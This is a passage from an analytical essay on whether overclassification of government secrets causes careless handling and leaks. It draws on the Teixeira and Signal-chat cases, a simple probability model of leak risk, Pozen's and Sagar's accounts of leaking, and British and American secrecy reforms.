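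Packing errors only partly explain the recent cases. Bosanko testified that no earlier administration had notable documents that were obviously missing, according to WISH-TV's *National Archives officials testify that every administration since Reagan has mishandled classified material*. Federal prosecutors charged Trump with deliberately keeping documents and obstructing their recovery, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 before trial. If the allegations were true, his rank would explain his conduct much better than a rushed move would, since few junior officials could have refused to return papers for so long.

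Classified documents also turn up in papers donated by members of Congress. Mark Bradley, who then ran the Information Security Oversight Office, told the committee that his office had received more than 80 calls since 2010 from libraries that had found them, mostly in collections from former members. Edmund Muskie, a senator and later secretary of state, took 98 classified papers that ended up at Bates College in Maine. The librarians there took the stamps seriously enough to call Washington, and a team came to collect the papers.

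About six calls a year is not many, though the figure includes only what librarians noticed. The pattern again suggests weak supervision, with convenience contributing, since a retiring senator ships whole filing cabinets and picking out the classified memos would take someone weeks. Overly broad classification might also contribute if the senator's staff had stopped noticing the stamps, but that cannot be judged from the number of calls.

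To learn why papers went astray, reviewers could check the recovered ones as auditors checked the withdrawn documents in 2006, and compare the results with a sample that the same office stored correctly. If the strays were much more trivial, staff had probably been careless with papers they thought unimportant. If the two groups were alike, nobody had been sorting the papers at all. If the strays were unusually interesting, someone had probably chosen them. If haste is to blame, one-term presidents should leave more strays per thousand pages, which the Archives could also check.

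### Jack Teixeira's unit

Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman, pleaded guilty in March 2024 to keeping and sharing secret defense information, which he had posted on the chat platform Discord. The Air Force inspector general's inquiry, published in December 2023, found that some colleagues knew of as many as four questionable incidents. A few who knew more deliberately kept details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The Bulwark reports that the Air Force disciplined Teixeira's leaders for missing warning signs and temporarily took away his wing's mission.

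Weak supervision is the best explanation here, and fear of overreaction helps explain why supervision was weak. Security rules require people to report colleagues, and that rule is harder to follow if they expect a minor lapse to end a colleague's career. The Bulwark article blames overclassification, since more secrets mean more networks, more staff to run them and more hurried vetting. That could explain how a young computer technician came to have a Top Secret clearance, but not why people who had noticed his behaviour kept quiet.

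The breadth of classification would look more important if his colleagues had thought the reports he was reading were trivial. Anonymous interviews could show whether they did. The Air Force could also compare units that run the same networks. If some units promptly report suspicious reading despite handling as many secrets as the others, local supervision explains the difference.

### The Signal chat

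On the evening of March 14, 2025, the commander of American forces in the Middle East emailed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth details of the next day's air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The email was marked Secret and not for release to foreign nationals. At 11:44 the next morning, about two hours before the strikes, Hegseth sent some of the same information from his personal phone to a group of 19 people on Signal, a commercial messaging app. One of them was the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake.

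The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that the commander's staff had classified the email correctly, so excessive marking doesn't explain the breach. Hegseth declined an interview but wrote that he had shared only general details that needed no classification or that he could safely declassify. The inspector general accepted that he had the authority to decide this, but found that he had broken a department rule against using personal phones and unapproved apps for nonpublic information, and had put American forces at risk.

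Convenience explains little of Hegseth's own conduct. Just before and during the strikes, he was in a secure room at his home with two aides. One was a communicator, from a team that handles the secretary's classified and unclassified calls and messages to senior officials anywhere in the world, at all hours. Few people in government can follow the rules more easily. A group chat on everyone's own phone may still have been easier for the other members, who worked in several departments.

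Rank is a better explanation for Hegseth's conduct. Anyone else in the department who received that email would have had to treat it as Secret, while Hegseth could decide that parts of it were not. An official told the inspector general's staff that Hegseth had posted the same plans in another group, "Defense Team Huddle", News From The States reported. If so, he was not just responding to the circumstances of one morning.

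There is better evidence among lower-ranking staff that burdensome rules lead to workarounds. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), a companion to the Signal report, summarises seven of the office's reports from 2021 to 2024. When the pandemic sent staff home, some parts of the department were not ready, and some employees reported using unauthorised video apps and their own laptops and phones to get their work done. Their respect for secrecy probably did not collapse in those few weeks, but the rules had suddenly become harder to follow. Poor tools caused this, and marking fewer documents would have helped only if staff could then have worked on them over ordinary channels.

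The messaging rule is also broad, covering all department information that officials have not cleared for public release. In principle, it applies to a note about a meeting much as it does to the timing of an air strike. Officials who use Signal for such notes every day may stop thinking before they send something more sensitive. Senior officials' saved messages could show whether this happened, with trivial scheduling first and operational details later. But the chat's settings had deleted some of Hegseth's messages before the inspector general could obtain them.

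Of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports, 22 were still open in December 2025. The inspector general asked for approved tools that work on phones and at different classification levels, special training for political appointees and senior officers, and a department-wide count of people using unapproved apps. The Pentagon's intelligence office offered a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a future survey, which the inspector general judged inadequate. A full count before and after the new tools arrived would show how much convenience matters. If senior officials kept using Signal after junior staff gave it up, the department would need more than better tools.

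## Whether broad secrecy produces more leaks

The official reviewers blamed broad secrecy for deliberate disclosures as well as careless handling, such as when an analyst emails a secret paper to his home account without meaning for strangers to read it. The Coolidge Committee and the Moynihan Commission both traced the deliberate disclosures largely to loyal senior officials.

A leak is a deliberate, unauthorised disclosure of restricted information to the press or public. Outsiders often find leaks hard to recognise, because an anonymous quotation in a newspaper may be a plant that the president or his close advisers approved. The law professor David Pozen, in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), coined the word "pleak" for the many disclosures between leaks and plants, which nobody clearly permitted or forbade. Whistleblowers reveal what they believe is abuse. Some go to an inspector general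 or a congressional committee, and others to a reporter, which American whistleblower laws never allow for classified information. Spies pass secrets privately to a foreign government.

These acts differ in what they reveal about respect for the rules. A planted story is no evidence either way, because nobody has disobeyed. A spy selling documents may take a Top Secret stamp very seriously, because it raises the price.

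### Headcount and disposition

Broad secrecy could produce more leaks by adding insiders or by making each insider more willing to leak. Suppose each insider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, whatever the others do. The table shows how the risk of leaks changes with the number of insiders or their willingness to leak.

| Insiders | Each one's yearly chance of leaking | Expected leaks a year | Chance of at least one leak |
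|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% |

Suppose each insider independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret. Expanding access from 1,000 insiders to 10,000 then raises the chance of at least one leak from about 10 percent to 63 percent, even if nobody's attitude changes. If contempt for the rules doubles each insider's chance of leaking, the figure rises to 86 percent. Doubling the number of insiders again, with no loss of respect for the rules, would have the same effect. Telling the two causes apart therefore requires the number of leaks per insider, not just the total.

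Clearing more people raises the risk only for secrets those people can reach. If 100 people can open the file on a particular agent, the chance that one of them leaks it this year is about 1 percent, however many others hold clearances for other things. A greater willingness to leak would affect this small group too, and could raise the chance to 2 percent. Leaks from tightly held programmes are therefore a better test of the reviewers' argument about respect than leaks from widely accessible networks.

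Access also determines how much a leaker can take. If an agency clears ten times as many people and lets each open ten times as many documents, the expected number of documents exposed rises a hundredfold. In *Secrecy in U.S. National Security*, Bruce, Beaghley and Jameson (2018) concluded that the most damaging leakers and spies, including Manning and Snowden, did so much harm because they could open files far beyond what their jobs required.

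### Whether clearances follow the number of secrets

For a review published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Bruce and his colleagues interviewed 25 officials and other experts, held a workshop for 40 and read the literature. They concluded that the government had almost certainly become worse at protecting secrets, and that this "probably correlates" with rapid growth in the number of secrets and the number of people cleared to see them.

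They had no measure of protection over time, and they said over 4 million people held security clearances but gave no earlier figure for comparison. They also blamed new technology, which is a serious rival explanation. As many as 86 percent of the American spies who started between 2010 and 2015 used information and communications technology, compared with 13 percent in the 1970s.

The paper's evidence for the growth in secrets is a table in which classification decisions rise 139-fold, from 396,115 in 1995 to 55.2 million in 2015. The comparison looks wrong because the 1995 figure, taken from Moynihan's foreword, matches the roughly 400,000 designations he described as Top Secret, whereas the 2015 figure covers all three classification levels. If 9 percent of markings in 1995 were Top Secret, which is the share the Moynihan Commission found for classified information overall, the full total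 that year was about 4.4 million and the growth was about 13-fold.

Clearances cannot have kept pace even with that. If they had, only about a third of a million people would have held one in 1995, which is hard to believe when 1.5 million federal employees could already classify documents in 1957. The total has been roughly flat in recent years, and *Overclassification overkill* (Cuillier, 2023) put it at more than 4.2 million.

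The number of clearances might not fall in step with the number of classified papers, because a person needs a clearance to read even one. Suppose that everyone in an office reads 20 classified papers a year, and officials declassify 90 percent of all papers at random. Each employee would still have an 88 percent chance of having at least one classified paper to read, so the office could withdraw only about one clearance in eight. A real cut would eliminate more clearances if it declassified whole subjects, since some offices would then have no secrets left. But many people need clearances because their office's computer network is classified, and they would need them however few secrets it held.

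Causation may also run the other way. Someone with a clearance and a classified email account creates new derivative markings every time he replies to a message, so hiring more cleared staff produces more secrets, at least as agencies count them.

### Evidence that overclassification makes people leak

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *A Vision for the Digital Age* (2020) is a prominent recent statement of the claim about disposition. The Board wrote that too much classification and too little declassification reduce confidence in the system, and that this "may encourage dangerous information leaks from within Government." Elsewhere in the document it dropped the "may" and wrote that overclassification and the declassification backlog "give rise to leaks and inadvertent disclosures". The endnote to that sentence is about the cost of classification. The Board's acting chair had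 been legal adviser to the National Security Council, so this is an informed opinion, but the Board gave no count of leaks, survey or example to support it.

Other writers have repeated the claim without adding evidence. Cuillier, for example, cited the Board. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Overclassification is an even bigger problem in an age of leak-hunting* made the claim more precise, arguing that improper classification gives employees an added incentive to leak, particularly if the information is embarrassing or reveals misconduct, and that a larger volume of secrets is harder to keep. The point about misconduct is more plausible than a general claim about volume, and it fits Mullen and Nadler's experiment, in which students stole more pens after a verdict that offended their moral beliefs.

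In the best-known survey of leakers, from the mid-1980s, Harvard's Institute of Politics questioned hundreds of current and former senior officials and a few members of Congress. Forty-two percent of those who replied had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. Bruce and colleagues cited the survey as showing that 42 percent admitted leaking classified information, but according to Pozen it contained no question about classified information. Only half of the people contacted replied, so the share among everyone contacted could have been anywhere from 21 to 71 percent. The survey's designers thought that 42 percent was probably too low.

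The officials surveyed most often said that it was appropriate to leak to correct false or misleading information, to draw attention to an issue or policy option, or to build support outside government. In 1984 Stephen Hess, who studied relations between officials and reporters, listed other motives, including vanity, winning a reporter's goodwill, settling a grudge, testing public reaction to a plan and exposing abuse. Of all these motives, only exposing abuse has an obvious connection with excessive secrecy. But neither Hess nor the survey's designers set out to ask about overclassification, and years of needless secrecy may have made officials less careful about what they tell reporters without their realizing it.

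Journalists and officials have consistently told researchers that senior officials leak far more often than career staff. Senior officials meet reporters often and can gain from a friendly story, while most career staff have little contact with the press and a lot to lose. The number of people with clearances is therefore a poor explanation for everyday leaks. In a hypothetical agency where 100 senior officials each have a 1 in 10 chance of leaking in a year, and 9,900 junior staff each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, there would be about ten leaks a year. Revoking half of the junior clearances would prevent about one leak every 20 years.

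If broad secrecy produces leaks, leaks should have increased as the number of secrets grew, but nobody has a reliable count. The Senate Intelligence Committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers in the first half of 1986, but published no comparable figure for later years. Agencies reported roughly 50 leaks a year to the Justice Department in the late 1990s and an average of 37 a year from 2005 to 2009, even though officials were classifying more and more documents. This is weak evidence against the claim, because agencies report only a small fraction of leaks and may have stopped bothering to report them. In 1951, President Truman cited a study that said 95 percent of secret information had already been published in newspapers and magazines. That figure can't be right, but it suggests that people thought government leaks were out of control long before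 officials were writing 50 million classified emails a year.

A comparison between agencies also fits poorly with the claim that broad secrecy produces more leaks. A senior intelligence officer told Bruce and colleagues that the problem was cleared officials outside the intelligence agencies, who did not realise how much damage they were doing. The reviewers largely agreed, and described a lax culture among the people who use intelligence rather than those who produce it. If handling needless secrets made people leak, the CIA, where even time cards were once Secret, ought to be among the worst offenders. Stricter vetting and less contact with reporters could also explain its apparent discipline. Two of the three reviewers had also spent their careers at the CIA, and intelligence officers have an interest in blaming others.

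### Why spies spy

Bruce and colleagues also counted spies, using studies by the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. Of 137 cases of Americans spying for Russia, its Warsaw Pact allies, China or Cuba, 86 involved Russia or the Soviet Union and 29 its allies. These figures group spies by the country they served, so they do not show how many had lost respect for secrecy rules. The well-known cases suggest other motives. Many early Cold War spies acted from ideology, while Aldrich Ames of the CIA was in debt when he sold Moscow the names of perhaps a dozen American agents, at least ten of whom were executed.

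The number of people with access could matter more, since each extra person is another possible recruit. But spying is very rare. American prosecutors have prosecuted somewhat more than 200 people for it since the Second World War, or about three a year. With 4 million cleared people, that is less than one case per million people per year, though some spies have surely escaped detection. If overclassification doubled everyone's willingness to spy, there would be about three more known cases a year, which would be almost impossible to trace to overclassification.

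### Leaks that serve the government

Pozen thinks leaks are largely part of how the secrecy regime works, whereas reviewers since Coolidge have treated them as a sign that it is failing. Under the Espionage Act of 1917 and other laws, almost any deliberate leak of classified information is probably a crime, and presidents regularly denounce leakers. Yet when Pozen wrote in 2013, the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media, most of them under President Obama. He put the historical indictment rate below 0.3 percent, even counting only the leaks that intelligence agencies had reported or officials had otherwise documented.

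The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and harder to try without revealing more secrets in court. Pozen accepts some of this but argues that the government has chosen not to use the tools it has:

- The reporter usually knows who the source was, and prosecutors can legally demand the name. The Justice Department's own policy makes such demands very rare, and the former officials Pozen interviewed did not resent the policy.
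- Presidents have not pressed for stronger laws. In 2000, President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information.
- Agencies could dismiss or reprimand leakers without a trial or much publicity, but they hardly ever do. Pozen asked the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for records of such penalties, and their records offices found none.

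He argues that this restraint mainly helps the White House plant stories, which works only if readers think that an anonymous disclosure might be a real leak. If the government punished every unauthorised leaker, people would conclude that any leaker who went unpunished was speaking for the president. When anonymous officials described the CIA's secret drone strikes in Yemen, for example, the administration could explain and defend the programme without officially admitting anything. This spared the Yemeni government embarrassment and made it harder for American groups to demand documents. Tolerating leaks also reassures Congress and the press that the president can't hide everything, and helps officials in different agencies learn what the others are doing.

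None of this requires a secret plan. Pozen compares leaking to judicial review, in which presidents may hate particular rulings and still benefit from having courts. He also found that informal discipline, such as colleagues shunning an official who discloses the wrong thing, partly substitutes for prosecution. But these social penalties affect junior staff much less.

If Pozen is right, the reviewers misread much of their evidence. A cabinet officer who tells a reporter about a secret programme may respect the classification system and believe that using it flexibly is part of his job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks* extended Pozen's argument, describing leaks as a safety valve and suggesting that even an unwelcome one helps to validate the system. On that view, a crackdown on leaks could reduce the system's legitimacy.

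Pozen's account still gives broad secrecy a role in causing leaks, but for a reason unrelated to lost respect for the rules. He argues that classification leaves so little on the public record that presidents need leaks to explain their own policies, because formal declassification is slow, contentious and impossible to undo. Narrower rules could be expected to reduce leaks by letting officials make the same points openly, as the Coolidge Committee wanted the services to do with their disagreements.

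### An objection to Pozen

Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, replied that this explains plants much better than unauthorised leaks. If the president and his senior advisers may disclose secrets as they see fit, plants break no law, so it is no mystery that they go unpunished. Plants also need little camouflage, since experienced observers can usually work out the source by asking who benefits. Senator John McCain and several journalists, for example, thought it obvious that the White House was behind the drone stories. By contrast, it is hard to see what the government gained from letting newspapers publish the National Security Agency's methods.

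Sagar thinks the government tolerates such leaks because stopping them would have unacceptable consequences. If prosecutors routinely forced American reporters to name their sources, leakers would go to foreign publishers, which was Snowden's justification for going to the Guardian. Pursuing leaks can also provoke a political backlash. In 2012, the Associated Press published details of an al-Qaeda bomb plot against the White House's wishes. When the Justice Department seized the AP's phone records, the newspaper industry directed its anger at the department. Sagar argues that the press can provoke such a backlash because Americans have distrusted state secrecy for half a century.

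Pozen is more convincing about senior officials and Sagar about everyone else. Sagar's argument also suggests that lost legitimacy can cause leaks even if insiders' attitudes don't change, because voters who think the government hides too much will punish presidents who pursue leakers, so leakers run less risk. Deterrence is weak whatever insiders think of the rules. Between 2005 and 2009, intelligence agencies sent the Justice Department 153 reports of leaks to the press. Investigators looked into 24 and identified 12 leakers, and prosecutors indicted one person.

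Enforcement has since increased. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press counted 11 leak prosecutions in Obama's eight years and seven in the first two and a half years of Trump's first term. Pozen had predicted that prosecutions would stay rare, and they did relative to the number of leaks. Nobody has shown whether the extra prosecutions reduced leaking.

### Secrets that any rule would cover

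The most harmful leaks tend to involve information that even a strong critic of overclassification would keep secret. Bruce and colleagues describe several. In August 1995, a front-page story in the New York Times identified a CIA source on terrorism, who disappeared soon afterwards and whom the agency presumes dead. Press reports based on leaked intelligence described how American satellites had spotted India's preparations for a nuclear test in 1995, and India used this information to hide its preparations in 1998. According to the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, terrorists changed how they communicated after Snowden's disclosures.

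Even a system with a tenth as many secrets would have classified all of this. Marking fewer harmless papers would have protected these core secrets only indirectly. The examples show that cutting trivial classification would not be enough. They are the worst that three specialists could find, so they cannot show what share of all leaks involves core secrets.

The total number of leaks is a misleading measure of whether narrower secrecy rules protect better. If officials stopped classifying half of what they now classify, the total would fall at once, because telling a reporter about a harmless memo would no longer count as a leak. The comparison has to count only disclosures of core secrets.

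Leaks from the White House are the hardest to explain by headcount. The Hudson Institute's *Secrecy, Leaks, and Selective Prosecution* points to the highly classified material in books by Bob Woodward and David Sanger, and says that White House aides and cabinet officials have leaked in every recent administration. These people would have access to secrets however few others did. Overclassification might have made them cynical, as Justice Stewart thought, but they also had an ordinary political motive and little fear of punishment. There is no reason to prefer cynicism as the explanation without knowing how often they would leak if less were classified.

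Snowden's case fits the headcount explanation much better. He was a contractor with access to an enormous range of files, and someone with his views would have done far less damage with access to only a few. Bruce and colleagues propose enforcing need-to-know by sorting classified information into categories, perhaps starting with about 100. An agency could do this without declassifying anything. But analysts in different categories might fail to connect related facts, the failure that led agencies to share more after the September 11 attacks.

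Whistleblowers raise a different problem, because the secrets that prompt them to leak may be correctly classified. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* explains that officials can classify a document describing unlawful conduct if it meets the ordinary test of harm, and that the executive order gives no weight to the public's interest in knowing. An employee who believes such a document proves a crime may well leak it even if every other secret at the agency is properly classified.

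Someone who leaks for moral reasons may still respect other secrets. Daniel Ellsberg gave the 7,000-page Pentagon Papers to the New York Times but held back four volumes of diplomatic material because he feared that publishing them would do serious harm. Manning was much less selective in giving WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables. This might be because contempt for some secrets had spread to all of them, but it might also be because Manning could copy a whole database quickly and had no time to read it.

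## What happened when secrecy rules were narrowed or widened

Since the 1970s, governments have several times narrowed their secrecy rules or tried to widen them. If the official reviewers were right, core secrets should have been kept better after the rules were narrowed and worse after they were widened.

None of these cases includes a before-and-after measure of leaks. The closest is an American count of handling errors in 1993 and 1994, which gives the reviewers little support. The rest of the evidence is indirect, such as prosecutions, a jury's verdict and the reactions of the people bound by the rules. Other things usually changed at the same time as the rules, most often because the Cold War ended or a scandal broke.

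### Britain's catch-all law

Section 2 of Britain's Official Secrets Act 1911 made it a crime to disclose any official information without authority. A committee under Lord Franks examined the section in 1971 and 1972 and found that it covered everything a Crown servant learned at work, "whatever its nature, whatever its importance".

Prosecutors brought only 23 cases under section 2 between 1945 and 1971, according to *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy* (Bartlett and Everett, 2017), a briefing for members of Parliament. The Franks committee thought that only this restraint saved the law from absurdity. It also found that people were unsure which disclosures carried a real risk of prosecution. They could not tell from the law, because an official who chatted about his work broke the same section as one who gave a newspaper a war plan.

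The committee wanted to keep criminal penalties only for "what is of real importance". Its main proposal would mostly have protected papers marked Secret or above on defence and internal security, foreign relations, and the currency and reserves. The committee would also have protected some other material, such as Cabinet documents and information useful to criminals.

Hansard's *Official Information (Franks Report)* (1973) records that ministers accepted in principle the committee's proposal to narrow the secrecy rules, but asked for exceptions. The Home Secretary wanted to protect everything connected with the security service, because intelligence work consists of combining small pieces of information. He also wanted to protect plans for the Budget and interest rates, and diplomats' frank remarks about their hosts, even when nobody would call them secret. Each request had a sensible reason,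 but together they would have restored much of the breadth that the committee wanted to remove.

He also saw a risk in the committee's own scheme. If the criminal law protected only papers marked Secret, officials would have a reason to mark more papers Secret. A narrow law that depends on a label can therefore cause overclassification unless someone checks the labels. The committee and the government agreed that a minister should check them and that his certificate would bind the court. One MP objected that the government would be judging its own case.

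No law followed. In 1976 a Labour Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, again called the section too broad and spoke of uncertainty about its enforcement (Hansard, 1976). *Secrecy and security* (Statewatch, 1977) sets out some critics' worry that a narrower law would be a stronger weapon, an "Armalite rifle". If they were right, a narrower law might reduce leaks because prosecutors would be more willing to use it, even if nobody's respect for secrecy changed.

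### Clive Ponting's jury

In 1984 Clive Ponting, a senior official in the Ministry of Defence, sent an opposition MP two documents about the sinking of the General Belgrano, an Argentine cruiser that a British submarine torpedoed during the Falklands War. Prosecutors charged him under section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911. He argued that the disclosure was in the public interest and that he could lawfully make it to a member of Parliament. The judge told the jury that the interests of the state meant the policies of the government of the day, and that Ponting's honest belief in a duty to leak was no defence, but the jury acquitted him in February 1985.

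The verdict looks like a real-life example of what happened in Nadler's mock trials, where some jurors refused to apply a law to a plainly guilty man. It also fits the Coolidge Committee's belief that rules people find unreasonable are hard to enforce. But jurors don't give reasons, and these jurors may have objected more to the government's conduct over the Belgrano than to the breadth of the law. A year earlier, Sarah Tisdall, a junior clerk who had leaked plans for the arrival of American cruise missiles, pleaded guilty under the same section and received six months in prison.

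Neither case shows that a broad law makes insiders leak. Tisdall said she objected to the defence secretary's plan to avoid questions in Parliament and was unhappy with government policy in general. The law's breadth caused problems later, when prosecutors had to persuade a jury that a crime had taken place. By the end of 1988, when the government introduced its own bill, few people still defended section 2.

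### Britain after 1989

The Official Secrets Act 1989, which took effect in March 1990, limits the crime of disclosure to six subjects, including intelligence, defence, international relations and information useful to criminals. Prosecutors must usually show that a disclosure by an ordinary official or contractor was damaging. Members of the intelligence services commit a crime by disclosing anything about their work, damaging or not.

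The scope of the criminal law therefore shrank greatly for most officials but hardly at all for spies. The effect on compliance is much less clear. A parliamentary answer in 2004 suggested that there had been fewer than one prosecution a year since the reform, and the 23 cases between 1945 and 1971 also average a little under one a year. These similar rates don't show that the reform had no effect on leaking, because prosecutions mostly reflect what an Attorney General is willing to bring to court.

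The later cases show how a narrower law works in court. In 2002 David Shayler, a former intelligence officer, went to prison for six months for giving documents to a newspaper. In 2008 prosecutors abandoned the case against Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office official accused of leaking papers about secret CIA flights and the government's contacts with Muslim groups. Documents they had to disclose would have undermined their claim that the leaks did damage. Supporters of narrower secrecy would want this result, because the Act spared a man whose disclosures could not be shown to have done harm.

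But a damage test can also protect people who did real harm, because the government may have to reveal more secrets to prove the damage. That is why the Home Secretary in 1973 opposed letting courts decide whether a leak had caused damage. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended that prosecutors no longer have to prove damage when public servants leak. They would instead have to prove something about the leaker's state of mind, and anyone accused could argue that the disclosure was in the public interest, according to Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure*. This would make it easier to prosecute ordinary leakers while giving whistleblowers a defence that neither Ponting nor Shayler had.

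The Law Commission's complaints about the older Acts had little to do with leaks. Its summary, *Protection of official data* (2025), quotes a parliamentary committee that called the regime "not fit for purpose" in a report about Russia. Open Rights Group's *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* (2017) criticised the commission's earlier consultation for not reviewing the results of past cases. If that is right, the commission, which was responsible for improving the law, did not ask whether the narrower Act had protected secrets better.

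After 1989, the Cold War also ended and the public gained a legal right to request government records. Parliament also created dozens of other disclosure offences, about 90 by one count in 2017, so the criminal law as a whole narrowed less than it would have under the 1989 Act alone.

The 1989 Act has no category for economic information, so Budget plans lost the criminal protection that ministers had insisted on in 1973, while defence plans kept theirs. A researcher could count how often newspapers revealed each kind of secret ahead of time in the ten years before and after 1990. If Budget leaks rose faster than defence leaks, fear of prosecution had probably been preventing some Budget leaks. Ministers may also have begun to brief reporters about the Budget on purpose, which would complicate the count.

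### American classification in the early 1990s

The United States seemed to narrow its secrecy sharply between the early 1970s and 1995. The number of officials who could make original classification decisions fell from almost 60,000 to fewer than 5,400. The number of classification actions also fell to the lowest on record. Yet the Moynihan Commission found it "particularly disturbing" that many people inside the government still believed the system classified too much and protected core secrets badly.

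These figures do not show that narrower rules restored respect, but the rules had narrowed less than the figures imply. Original classifiers made only about 6 percent of markings. The other 94 percent were derivative markings, which about three million government and industry employees could make. Cutting the number of original classifiers by nine-tenths did not remove those employees' authority to mark documents.

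Total classification fell by 26 percent in a single year, to 4.8 million actions. The Information Security Oversight Office's *1994 Report to the President* (1995) attributes the decline to the end of the Cold War and cuts in the size of government. Officials were probably doing less secret work, rather than being more selective about what they classified.

In the earlier worked example, an office marked 10,000 documents, of which 500 were real secrets, and its staff could handle 1,000 with care. Suppose its business halves, so that it marks 5,000 documents, of which 250 are real secrets. A marked document still has only a 5 percent chance of being important, so the stamp is no more informative than before. Staff can now handle a fifth of the documents with care instead of a tenth, but if the government also halves the staff, the share falls back to a tenth. Ending needless marking would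 have been a much better test.

Agencies' own inspections give the closest thing to a before-and-after measure. The oversight office counted the infractions, or minor breaches of the rules, that inspectors found each year. Agencies carried out 12,753 inspections in fiscal 1994, down from 19,266 the year before, so the table also gives infractions as a rate.

| Infraction | Found in 1993 | Found in 1994 | Per 100 inspections, 1993 | Per 100 inspections, 1994 |
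|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong markings | 10,416 | 5,287 | 54 | 41 |
| Improper storage | 5,150 | 4,490 | 27 | 35 |
| Overclassification | 683 | 555 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| All types, including those not listed | about 18,700 | 12,961 | 97 | 102 |

The rate of storage violations, the category closest to the casual attitude the Coolidge Committee described, rose by about a third in the year when new classification fell by a quarter. Staff made fewer mistakes in marking papers, perhaps because they marked fewer of them, but they did not store them more securely.

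Little can be concluded from this. The Defense Department accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the missing inspections, so the mix of offices inspected changed. If security staff cancelled routine visits and kept those where they expected trouble, the rate would rise even if everyone behaved as before. The oversight office also doubted that every agency had an effective inspection programme. The safes still held decades of older papers, so employees might hardly have noticed that fewer new ones were arriving.

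Leaks are even harder to track. In *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Steven Aftergood wrote that new classification had dropped to about 3 million actions a year and that leaks were "more common than ever". He gave no count of leaks, and agencies report too few of them to the Justice Department to provide a reliable one.

Some of the other reforms both simplified the rules and let many more people see secrets, which could have opposite effects on leaks. The number of compartments protecting intelligence fell from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s to about 300. For example, officials moved about 95 percent of one kind of satellite imagery out of a compartment and down to the ordinary Secret level so that soldiers could use it. If leaks of imagery had then risen, a critic could have blamed the simpler rules even if the extra readers were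 the cause.

Officials also told the commission that they sometimes classified information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. Agencies used at least 52 different markings for sensitive unclassified material, and recipients often did not know what they meant. Officials who cannot rely on these markings will classify the material instead, so narrowing what can be classified may fail unless the markings for unclassified material work.

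### High fences around nuclear secrets

The Energy Department came closer to doing what the reviewers wanted. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, promoted openness, and in December 1993 she disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had kept secret. In 1995 a National Academy of Sciences panel advised the department to build high fences around narrow areas, meaning strict protection for a few well-defined subjects and little or none for the rest.

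The department also set up a wide-ranging review of what it kept secret under the Atomic Energy Act, using nuclear scientists, historians and officials from other agencies. This was a better method than cutting the number of classifiers, because people who understood weapons went through the subjects and asked which ones still mattered. They could release obsolete facts while keeping warhead design secret. Their draft, like three earlier studies the department had commissioned, called for abolishing the separate category of Formerly Restricted Data, which still exists.

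Nobody measured whether laboratory staff took better care of what remained secret, and the experiment did not last long enough to tell. Aftergood wrote in 1997 that Congress was already making an effort to resist the Clinton administration's secrecy reforms. Then a spy scandal broke, and in 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information about American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced in the arsenal.

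The suspected loss of W-88 information dated from the 1980s, when the broader rules were in force, so the openness policy O'Leary later introduced cannot have caused it. The case is also weak evidence for narrower secrecy. Warhead designs were classified under both policies, and one suspected theft does not show that staff had guarded them badly because they had too many other secrets to protect.

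Congress nevertheless turned against declassification. In 1998 it required reviewers to search historical records page by page for nuclear data before release, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any. A year later it extended the search to records already open. This history matters for anyone planning narrower secrecy rules, because opponents could blame a few years of openness for a breach that had happened earlier, and nobody could answer them with a measure of how well secrets were protected.

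Congress ordered polygraph tests for laboratory staff with access to the most sensitive nuclear programmes. Many scientists resented them, and in 2002 a National Academies panel concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to screen employees for security. Strict security measures can therefore reduce staff's respect for a secrecy regime even if they protect only information that everyone agrees should be secret.

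### Satellites and Gates's higher walls

Export controls restrict technology without necessarily making it secret. Until 1999 the Commerce Department licensed exports of commercial communications satellites, much as it did for other civilian goods with possible military uses. In the mid-1990s, American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate rocket failures that had destroyed American-built satellites, and politicians feared that this had helped China's missile programme. Congress responded with a law, effective March 1999, that put commercial satellites and their parts on the State Department's munitions list, which also covers tanks and missiles.

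The rule now covered many parts that foreign companies could buy elsewhere. It also affected university scientists who built research satellites with foreign colleagues. The clearest reaction came from a European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, which built satellites without American parts and sold them as free of American rules. Chinese rockets launched some of them.

The foreign buyers had legally arranged their business so that the rule did not apply to them, which an official with a Top Secret clearance can't easily do. A restriction can thus be widely obeyed while covering less and less of the technology that matters. This supports the Coolidge Committee's advice against trying to protect what too many others already have.

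In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates argued for stricter export controls on fewer items, quoting Frederick the Great's maxim that whoever defends everything defends nothing. He said a British transport plane had sat disabled in Australia for hours, even though the part was available, because the law required the Australians to get American permission before repairing it. He wanted one control list, one licensing agency, one enforcement centre and one computer system.

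He argued mainly that officials who review thousands of routine requests from allies have less time for the few that matter. Like the Seitz task force's argument, his did not depend on exporters having lost respect for the law, though the story about the plane suggests how they might. He was also defending a reform that American manufacturers wanted for commercial reasons, and his examples concerned delay, not stolen technology.

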